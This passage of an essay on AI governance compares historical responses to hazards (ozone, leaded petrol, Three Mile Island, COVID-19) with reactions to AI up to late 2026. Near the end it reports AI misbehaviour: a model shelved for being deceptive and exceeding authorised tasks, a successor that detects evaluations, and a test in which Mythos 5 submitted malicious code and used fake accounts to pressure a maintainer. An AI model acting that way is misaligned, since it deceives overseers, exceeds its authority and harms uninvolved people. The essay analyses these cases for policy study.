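The ozone negotiators had a credible promise of substitutes but no finished product. The essay *What does it take to ban a thing?* reflects the common view that substitutes were ready, stating that DuPont had successfully developed alternatives by 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe's account is more qualified. DuPont's scientists had identified replacements by the late 1970s but found them too toxic or too costly, and in 1986 the industry conceded only that it could develop substitutes within five years. DuPont introduced its first refrigerants free of ozone-depleting chlorine in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. After the negotiations, electronics companies surprised DuPont by cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or by changing the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

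A rule can therefore lead companies to develop some of the solutions it depends on. For AI, the equivalent of DuPont's promise would be good reason to think that developers could make very capable systems controllable within a few years. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can offer such a reason.

### Choosing the cases

Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and four episodes can cover at most four of them. That is too few to tell which condition made the difference. The list of conditions also came from some of these episodes, so its fit with them doesn't test whether it is right.

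Lists of precedents for AI are also biased towards famous cases. They tend to include ozone and Chernobyl and leave out leaded petrol. In 1924 several workers making the lead additive in New Jersey died of poisoning, and some public health experts warned about exhaust fumes. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. The EPA began to restrict lead in petrol only in 1973, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Leaded petrol was profitable, and its wider harm was slow and hard to see. Some dangers from AI may resemble it more than they resemble a reactor explosion.

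Looking at technologies in general, instead of only at scares, gives a bleaker picture. Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that societies adopt new technology by default and reject remarkably little of it. But most inventions threaten nobody, so their acceptance is no evidence about how people treat a serious danger. *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"* (Kidd, 2022) asks whether warnings like Hiroshima lead to programmes of strategic deterrence by default. The bombing showed what nuclear weapons could do, and several governments responded by building them. A sample that includes Hiroshima would therefore give a higher *h*, the chance that the reaction itself causes the catastrophe, than a sample of environmental treaties.

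### When societies do too much

Forecasters can also underestimate how strongly a society will respond. Walker records that federal experts projected less than one fatal cancer from the Three Mile Island radiation among people living within fifty miles. Yet American utilities stopped ordering reactors and by early 1985 had cancelled 28 plants, some of them nearly complete. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cites a statistical analysis in which the accident was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths if it had displaced fossil fuels.

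The accident explains only part of that. Hultman and Koomey point out in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, so it can explain at most 60% of them. Walker lists other causes, including falling demand for electricity, high interest rates and huge cost overruns. Still, if the reaction to the accident caused only 1% of the deaths in Poberejsky and Gex's estimate, it would have killed 23,000 people, far more than the radiation did.

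The episode is evidence against forecasting that people will dismiss any AI failure short of mass death. A frightening failure with few victims could lead to restrictions far out of proportion to the damage. It is less certain that those restrictions would last, because investors were already losing confidence in nuclear power by 1979, whereas AI is attracting enormous investment.

### Profit and military value

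*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* treats the accident as one of the few available baselines, but cautions that the AI industry could be much more influential by the time of a serious accident than the nuclear industry was. Companies in the earlier cases also had alternatives. Utilities that gave up on reactors could burn coal, and DuPont could sell more expensive substitute chemicals. An AI developer that withdrew its most capable model would have nothing comparable to offer until it had built a safer one that worked as well.

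Maxwell and Briscoe draw a similar contrast with climate change, where they expect the costs of action to fall heavily on particular industries. But they stress that companies in the same industry rarely have identical interests. An AI developer that already met an expensive safety standard might lobby to impose it on its rivals, just as DuPont wanted a treaty that would bind European producers.

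AI's military value is a more serious difference. Governments gave up no advantage in war by accepting a duty to report reactor accidents, and a similar duty for AI accidents is fairly easy to imagine. They would find it much harder to accept limits on what AI systems can do, because the leading countries' armed forces could gain a great deal from the restricted abilities.

The leading countries would also have to trust one another. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting in 1975. In the same period, their government was building up a secret programme to make weapons with genetic engineering, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. Western governments began to learn the programme's true scale only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

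## What COVID-19 shows

Soares cites COVID-19 as evidence that even a huge warning changes little, while people who expect governments to act can point to the lockdowns and vaccines. Both have a case, because governments did some things badly and others well. Governments can be judged separately on whether they prepared, acted early, acted strongly once people were dying, and did much afterwards to prevent another pandemic. Each answer supports a different estimate of *r*, the chance of an adequate response. Which estimate fits AI depends mostly on how much harm people would see while they could still do something about it.

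### Preparation

Governments had plenty of warning before COVID-19. In *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, the economist Tim Harford (2020) lists SARS in 2003, two influenza scares and Ebola as near misses. He compares them to Hurricane Ivan, which turned away from New Orleans a year before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. In autumn 2019, a board set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank warned of "a cycle of panic and neglect" and estimated that a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 would cost $3 trillion.

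In October 2019 a group that included Johns Hopkins University published the first Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* points out that both were among the worst-hit countries by June 2020. Jamaica and Fiji, which the index had ranked among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the virus by then.

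Several researchers compared the scores with death rates. If better-prepared countries lost fewer people, the correlation, which ranges from −1 to +1, should be clearly negative. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of +0.31 with deaths per million up to July 2020, so higher-scoring countries tended, weakly, to have higher death rates. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies concluded that the index had failed its first real test.

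The index matched outcomes better later in the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the UK. Higher scores went with worse outcomes early in the pandemic (a correlation of +0.52), had no correlation with outcomes by the end of 2020, and went with better outcomes by July 2021 (−0.55). Vaccines arrived in between, and countries with strong health systems may have delivered them faster.

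Some of the early failure also came from comparing unlike countries. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations and to record deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both. In the uncorrected figures for the first 300 days, each additional 10% on the index was associated with about 3% more deaths, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After the corrections, it was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the margin of error ran from 19% fewer to no difference.

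The index therefore measured something real, but it was a poor guide to which governments would do well in the first months. Taiwan, which the index left out, had rebuilt its epidemic controls after SARS and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020 among some 23 million people. It is much easier to count laboratories and written plans than to judge whether leaders will use them. A forecaster who counts AI safety institutes and testing laws will have the same difficulty.

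A good reputation for preparedness may even have done harm. Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic found in its first report that the country's belief in its own readiness was "dangerously mistaken", according to the Morning Star. In early 2020 the health department was still assuring ministers that the country was well prepared.

### Acting early

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report covers the decisions governments made in response to the pandemic. *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments as "too little, too late". The BBC reports that, in the inquiry's view, the virus was clearly a serious and immediate threat by the end of January 2020. Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case it could infect up to 80% of the population. Yet life went on almost as normal through February, which the inquiry's chair,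 Heather Hallett, called "a lost month".

Britain was testing too few people to see how widely the virus had spread. By 13 March it was clear that the country had several times more cases than scientists had estimated. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. The inquiry cites modelling in which locking down one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It also says that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

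A week matters this much because infections grow exponentially. If they double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week. Legislatures rarely act within a week, and the fastest international agreement to follow an earlier technology scare came five months after Chernobyl.

The estimate has limits. The BBC notes that the inquiry did not conclude that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's total of 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic, because later events could have raised or lowered that number. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) argues that the inquiry ignored peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality. But even a critic of lockdowns could accept that the government wasted February, when it could have bought protective equipment and expanded testing.

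Many of the UK government's scientific advisers, like its politicians, misjudged the danger in early March 2020, so the politicians were not simply ignoring the scientists. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, says experts advised against serious restrictions early on. He has an interest in saying so, because the inquiry criticised him severely, but the inquiry also found caution about a lockdown among the government's scientific advisers. It criticised Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, for not wanting the UK to be the first country to give up on containing the virus. Giving advisers more influence, which Soares doubted would happen, would therefore not have been enough in early March.

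The delays in the second wave are harder to excuse, because by autumn 2020 ministers had seen the harm that acting late could do, and scientists widely expected infections to rise again. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and it began a two-week lockdown on 23 October. The UK government imposed only weak restrictions in England until a second national lockdown began on 5 November. All four governments were late again in December, when a more contagious variant, Alpha, spread. They did better in spring 2021, when they postponed lifting some restrictions because of the Delta variant. It had taken them about a year, and three late responses, to learn to act sooner. The inquiry did not publish its findings on these decisions until November 2025, and the UK government (2026) responded in March 2026, six years after the first lockdown.

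Some governments were much faster. New Zealand locked down before it had reported a single death, and it kept the virus out for most of the next two years. Closing its borders can protect a careful country from a virus, but it could not keep out an AI system that had escaped a careless country's control and could copy itself across the internet. For that kind of danger, the response of the slowest government with a leading AI developer matters more than the average government's response.

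### Acting strongly once people were dying

When hospitals began to fill, governments went further than almost anyone would have predicted in 2019. Months before the pandemic, WHO guidance on influenza had advised against closing borders or quarantining people exposed to the virus, however severe the outbreak. None of Britain's four governments had planned for a compulsory lockdown. Chris Whitty told the Covid inquiry that nobody had previously used the law to lock down a whole society, according to *Britain locked down too late, Professor Chris Whitty tells Covid inquiry* (2023). By early April 2020, governments had ordered or advised around half of the world's people to stay at home. They committed nearly $14 trillion that year to support their economies and health systems.

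The speed of vaccine development was just as surprising. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the UK began vaccinating people on 8 December. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

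These events are good evidence for Schubert's claim that forecasters underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. They also include a famous warning that people mistook for a prediction. In March 2020, another team at Imperial calculated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Critics later cited the much lower death toll as proof that the team had been wrong, although the government had acted in the meantime.

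We can draw different lessons for AI from the lockdowns and the vaccines. Vaccine companies had strong reasons to cooperate, since governments paid them to develop a product in wide demand. Their success suggests that a rich country could fund a technical remedy very quickly if scientists knew roughly what to build. It is little evidence of whether a government would order its most valuable companies to stop developing AI.

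Lockdowns are better evidence about that, because governments deliberately closed much of their own economies. But the closures lasted weeks or months at a time, while television showed overcrowded intensive care wards. A limit on AI development might have to last for years, and if it worked there would be no victims to show why it was needed. The lockdowns therefore support a high *r* for dangers that visibly kill many people before becoming uncontrollable, but are only weak evidence about other dangers.

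### The dispute over behavioural fatigue

British officials also misjudged the public. In early March 2020, they suggested that if restrictions began too soon, people would tire of them and stop complying when the epidemic was at its worst. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence for this idea, which became known as "behavioural fatigue".

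The psychologist Stephen Reicher, one of the government's behavioural advisers, later blamed advice from people outside his field. According to the BMJ's *People's Covid Inquiry* (2021), he told an unofficial inquiry that officials treated the public as a problem, when research shows that people tend to support one another in a crisis. He said that more than 90% of people understood and obeyed the message to stay at home. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit inside the British government, also says the reliance on fatigue was at odds with behavioural science.

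It is still unclear who was responsible for the idea of behavioural fatigue. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, describes how a group of outside academics advised on behaviour while the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams. She found that this arrangement sometimes left nobody accountable for the advice, and she cites behavioural fatigue as an example.

The best British data suggest that the fear of falling compliance was exaggerated. *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* followed 50,000 UK adults for the first 11 months of the pandemic. Average compliance was high in the first lockdown, fell only slightly by mid-autumn 2020, and returned to a similar level in the winter. A minority complied much less after the first wave, and their compliance never fully returned to its earlier level. Participants reported their own behaviour,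 so true compliance was probably lower. The trend is more reliable than the level, unless participants became more willing to lie over time.

Adherence fell more in other countries. A review, *To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance*, cites an American study in which adherence fell in every region between April and November 2020, with the largest drop in social distancing. *Predictors for adherent behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people who reported less fatigue took more precautions. It also cites a survey of about 20,000 people in Spain whose adherence fell between April and September.

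Fatigue may not have caused these declines. *Behavioral Fatigue* argues that the term should mean something like muscle fatigue, in which people become less able to keep doing something the longer they do it, and recover with rest. People who break the rules because they miss their friends, or because the news has stopped covering the virus, are not fatigued in this sense. In the Spanish survey, money mattered more as time went on, a problem a government can fix by paying people to stay at home. Leaders' conduct mattered too. In one British poll, almost half of respondents said that the reports in late 2021 of parties in Downing Street made them unlikely to follow Christmas restrictions.

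Even if lockdown fatigue was real, it would have been a weak reason to delay the lockdown in March 2020. Infections were multiplying so fast that starting earlier would have meant fewer infections to bring down and probably a shorter lockdown for people to put up with.

Here an overly pessimistic forecast of the public's response affected what the government did. The same could happen with AI. A minister who assumes voters would never accept losing a popular AI product might not propose a restriction that most of them would support. A forecaster should therefore look for polls or trials of the particular measure, and give little weight to what officials believe the public will tolerate.

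### Preventing another pandemic

Soares judged governments mainly by whether they restricted gain-of-function research on viruses. The United States had restricted it before COVID-19. In the summer of 2014 a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS deadlier or more contagious. In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a framework that required a panel to review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, because few met the framework's narrow definition.

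COVID-19 killed millions but at first led to a much weaker response than the 2014 laboratory accidents, which killed nobody and led to a three-year pause. One likely reason is that the causes of the accidents were known, whereas scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

Soares wrote in October 2022 that efforts to change policy had achieved "approximately nothing". Within three months Congress had barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic viruses in China and other "countries of concern". In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader review policy, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that went further, ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran and telling agencies to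 suspend such work elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy.

The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer, including studies of tuberculosis, which many scientists did not consider a pandemic risk. The order gave the White House 120 days to produce the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The order also called for a plan to cover privately funded research, which a halt in federal grants does not affect.

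Soares's claim no longer holds for American public money, but it still holds for a global ban, the goal he told people to pursue, since no international agreement restricts this research. In August 2025 the online supplement If Anyone Builds It suggested that the problem might even have become harder to solve because it had become more political.

But politics also helped bring about the American restrictions. The 2025 order had more to do with a change of president than with new evidence about the virus, and Trump's administration favoured the theory that COVID-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a proposal can go unadopted for years until the political mood suits it. This dependence on politics also makes the policy fragile, because another president could revoke the order in a day.

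Governments did little better on money and treaties. President Biden's main spending plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the version that became law in 2022 had none of it. According to one advocate, supporters had enough friends in the administration to get the money proposed but too little public support to protect it from rival demands. This is what we would expect from Healy and Malhotra's work on disaster spending.

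In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement. The United States had left the talks. The agreement commits countries to better disease surveillance and sets out how vaccine makers would reserve part of their production for the WHO in a pandemic. It does not limit gain-of-function research, and it states that the WHO cannot order lockdowns. Governments left the hardest question, how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to an annex they had to finish before any country could ratify the agreement. Like the conventions signed after Chernobyl, the agreement deals mostly with cooperation after a disaster begins.

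### Krakovna's lessons for slow AI progress

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, drew lessons from the pandemic in its first months. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) is about a future in which AI transforms the world gradually. She uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which progress counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find such a future reassuring because it gives society time to learn from early problems, notice warning signs and agree that the danger is serious.

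Krakovna argued that societies had all these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had fought SARS, but the new virus spread through people without symptoms, so the methods used against SARS did not fully work. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, and most failed to stock up on masks or expand testing. Many people still dismissed the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. She concluded that unless institutions improve, slow progress in AI might not be much safer than fast progress.

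Readers of her post disputed the comparison. One pointed out that most institutions had moved from ignorance to action in about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the danger took years to develop. He admitted AI might never produce the sense of crisis that made governments act so fast in March 2020. He also expected the underlying causes of AI failures to stay much the same as systems improved, so engineers could study them in weaker systems first. Another reader thought the pandemic was more like sudden AI progress, because the virus appeared suddenly, while people would see gradually improving AI in use around them.

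Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the months after the virus appeared were a better model for AI progress over months, and the years of neglected preparation before 2020 were a better model for slow progress. But she doubted that familiarity with AI would alarm people. If every home had a robot, she thought, some owners would conclude that AI was harmless because their own robot had never tried to take over the world. She said the pandemic response had mildly surprised her, given how competent she had thought institutions were, and had changed her assessment of AI risk only a little.

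Her point about consensus applies most directly to AI. British advisers held back partly because they did not want to be the first to declare that containment had failed, and a regulator who wants to restrict an AI system before its rivals' regulators do will face the same pressure. The lesson from SARS also applies if more capable systems fail in new ways, for example by hiding faults that weaker systems showed. It applies much less if the reader who expected the causes to stay the same is right. Researchers may be able to settle that question by experiment, but not by studying the pandemic further.

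Krakovna was slightly more hopeful when she reviewed the post after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. Canada and the UK had imposed travel bans when Omicron was already spreading there, and they should have known that the bans would not work. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster than in 2020, and that smaller AI disasters might give institutions similar practice. Omicron was a new version of a virus that governments had fought for almost two years, and she was hopeful only about warning signs similar to those institutions had seen before.

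## How governments, militaries and publics have reacted to AI so far

Krakovna hoped that smaller AI disasters would give institutions practice. Institutions have had some practice since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and their reactions are the most direct evidence available about *r*, the chance of an adequate response. These reactions show what prompts governments and companies to act, and how long they take. They don't prove that a government could prevent a catastrophe, because no AI incident has yet come close to one.

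### Regulators

Regulators have been quickest to act on harms with obvious victims. Around the end of 2025, users found that X's chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. European legislators were already amending the EU's AI Act, and they added a ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply, about eleven months after the scandal. The US Congress has passed very little on AI, but the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Only two members of the House voted against it.

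Most of the AI Act took much longer. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating a draft that barely covered general-purpose models. They added duties for developers of these models, and the duties took effect in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Companies that make the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control under the EU's code of practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or require it to withdraw a model from the European market. The EU made these rules binding while the danger was still largely hypothetical, which counts against the most pessimistic forecasts of how governments would respond. But most of the leading developers are American, so Europe was mainly restricting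 other countries' companies.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies complained about the cost, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow were not ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment, which also contains the nudification ban, took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. If the new dates hold, the first of the postponed rules will apply 80 months after the Commission proposed the Act, whereas the amendment took about eight months to pass. The delay is only limited evidence of how governments would respond to catastrophic risks, because few of the postponed rules were meant to prevent a catastrophe.

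In August 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down completely, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

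Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a shutdown capability, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. No particular accident prompted either bill, and SB 53 costs the industry much less than the earlier bill would have.

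California is far tougher on driverless cars, which it already licenses. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to a Fortune article that month, several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that, by its own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

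The Waymo case is evidence that officials sometimes act on incidents without casualties. But California could act because the cars needed its permission to drive, and no American authority issues licences to train AI models.

Federal policy has changed with the president. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration has since tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced models.

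China regulated chatbots sooner than Europe or the United States. Its rules took effect in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, and require security assessments for chatbots that could influence public opinion. Political content was a major concern, but officials have since begun to address other dangers. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a government policy document released in September 2026, adds loss of control to its list of risks. Officials have also announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI systems, but these plans are not yet binding.

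### Militaries

Armed forces have mostly reacted to AI by buying it. The American military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to find potential targets in drone footage and other data, dates from 2017, and an estimated 80,000 people now use it. Image recognition reportedly made targeting about ten times faster, and language models a further five times faster. In April 2026, Ukrainian soldiers captured a Russian position using only unmanned vehicles. The Ukrainian General Staff says robots have reduced casualties by up to 30%, which gives any army a strong reason to want more of them.

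Commanders buy these systems to win wars, so most of these purchases are not strictly responses to dangerous AI. But some commanders also buy AI because they fear what a rival will do with it. Buying out of fear could raise *h*, the chance that the response itself causes a catastrophe.

Companies have tried to limit military use of AI, with little effect on what armies can buy. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven, and other companies took over the work. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. OpenAI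 quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Governments have also found it hard to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A United Nations resolution on such weapons passed by 164 votes to five, with China abstaining, according to Breaking Defense. China says it supports a ban, but it defines autonomous weapons as only those that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off once they are in use. That definition excludes the vast majority of systems an army might want to build.

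### Trump and Xi

The United States and China made their first agreement on military AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (White House statement, quoted in The Star, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). China had previously resisted making a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Little further cooperation followed until 2026 (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*).

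New capabilities then put AI on the diplomatic agenda without a disaster. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks. The presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. American media reported that they had planned to discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, though The Wire China cautions that nobody had officially confirmed this. According to the headline of an article by Stan (2026), the last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing.

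By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next U.S.-China summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), although Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). After the summit in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet promising a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. The notification convention signed after Chernobyl left governments similar room not to report accidents.

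CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created. The two militaries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The memorandum would help in any military emergency, though the announcement did not mention AI.

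Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

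| Date | Commitment | How governments recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | White House statement |
| May 2026 | Start a dialogue on AI | Officials on both sides confirmed it |
| September 2026 | Hold a meeting of the dialogue by November and open a channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet |
| September 2026 | Sign a memorandum on military crisis communication | Official release after the summit |
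| November 2026 | Keep AI "always under human control" | One line in China's official account |
| November 2026 | Adopt "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters |
| November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions and bar autonomous AI from major military actions | Bessent's television interview |

The last commitment would restrict armies more than anything else agreed in 2026, but it is the least well documented. Even a written version would not settle what counts as a "major" action, or whether a person who approves a list of targets without time to check them is "involved". Thorbecke calls the commitment the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

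Lack of trust is the larger obstacle. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials seem to fear that AI safety could become another excuse for restrictions. A column in the Jewish World Review quotes Xi as calling in July for human control of AI while objecting to "overstretching the national security concept". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

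### Publics

Americans became more worried about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, and have stayed worried. The Pew Research Center found that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, but concern did not rise. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

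These answers are weak evidence of salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote. A person can favour strict AI rules and still choose a candidate based only on food prices. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI.

The midterm elections of November 2026 provide better evidence. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are problems people can see in their own lives. A politician elected after campaigning on electricity bills may vote to restrict data centres without having a view on the risk of losing control of AI, but the restriction could still slow AI development.

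Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups favouring safety rules did well. One industry group, Leading the Future, had raised more than $125 million in 2025. The result suggests that the industry's money can lose once voters are paying attention, although Olson's theory would predict that it wins. The contest was also partly between companies, since Anthropic had given $20 million to a group on the other side. Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

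### Companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

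Amodei gave details in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

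Amodei's plan could be good even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's interests. DuPont also had selfish reasons to back limits on CFCs, and the resulting treaty succeeded. A better reason to doubt the plan is that nobody has enacted it, and Anthropic can keep building stronger models while it waits for a law.

Despite fierce commercial competition, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour before its planned release in October. Reuters reported in September that, according to OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

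The delay was short, however, and OpenAI's response was less extensive than NASA's after the Apollo 1 fire. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It says the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. OpenAI also documented more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated, which makes good test results harder to trust.

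Chinese companies have begun to take similar steps. Developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026, according to an analysis cited by Thorbecke. In recent weeks Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests for severe risks. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. All these decisions were voluntary, so a company could reverse them if a competitor pulled ahead.

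### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally provided a small warning shot. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how models took unsanctioned actions against real people during tests of their hacking skills. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the incident does not show that Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary use.

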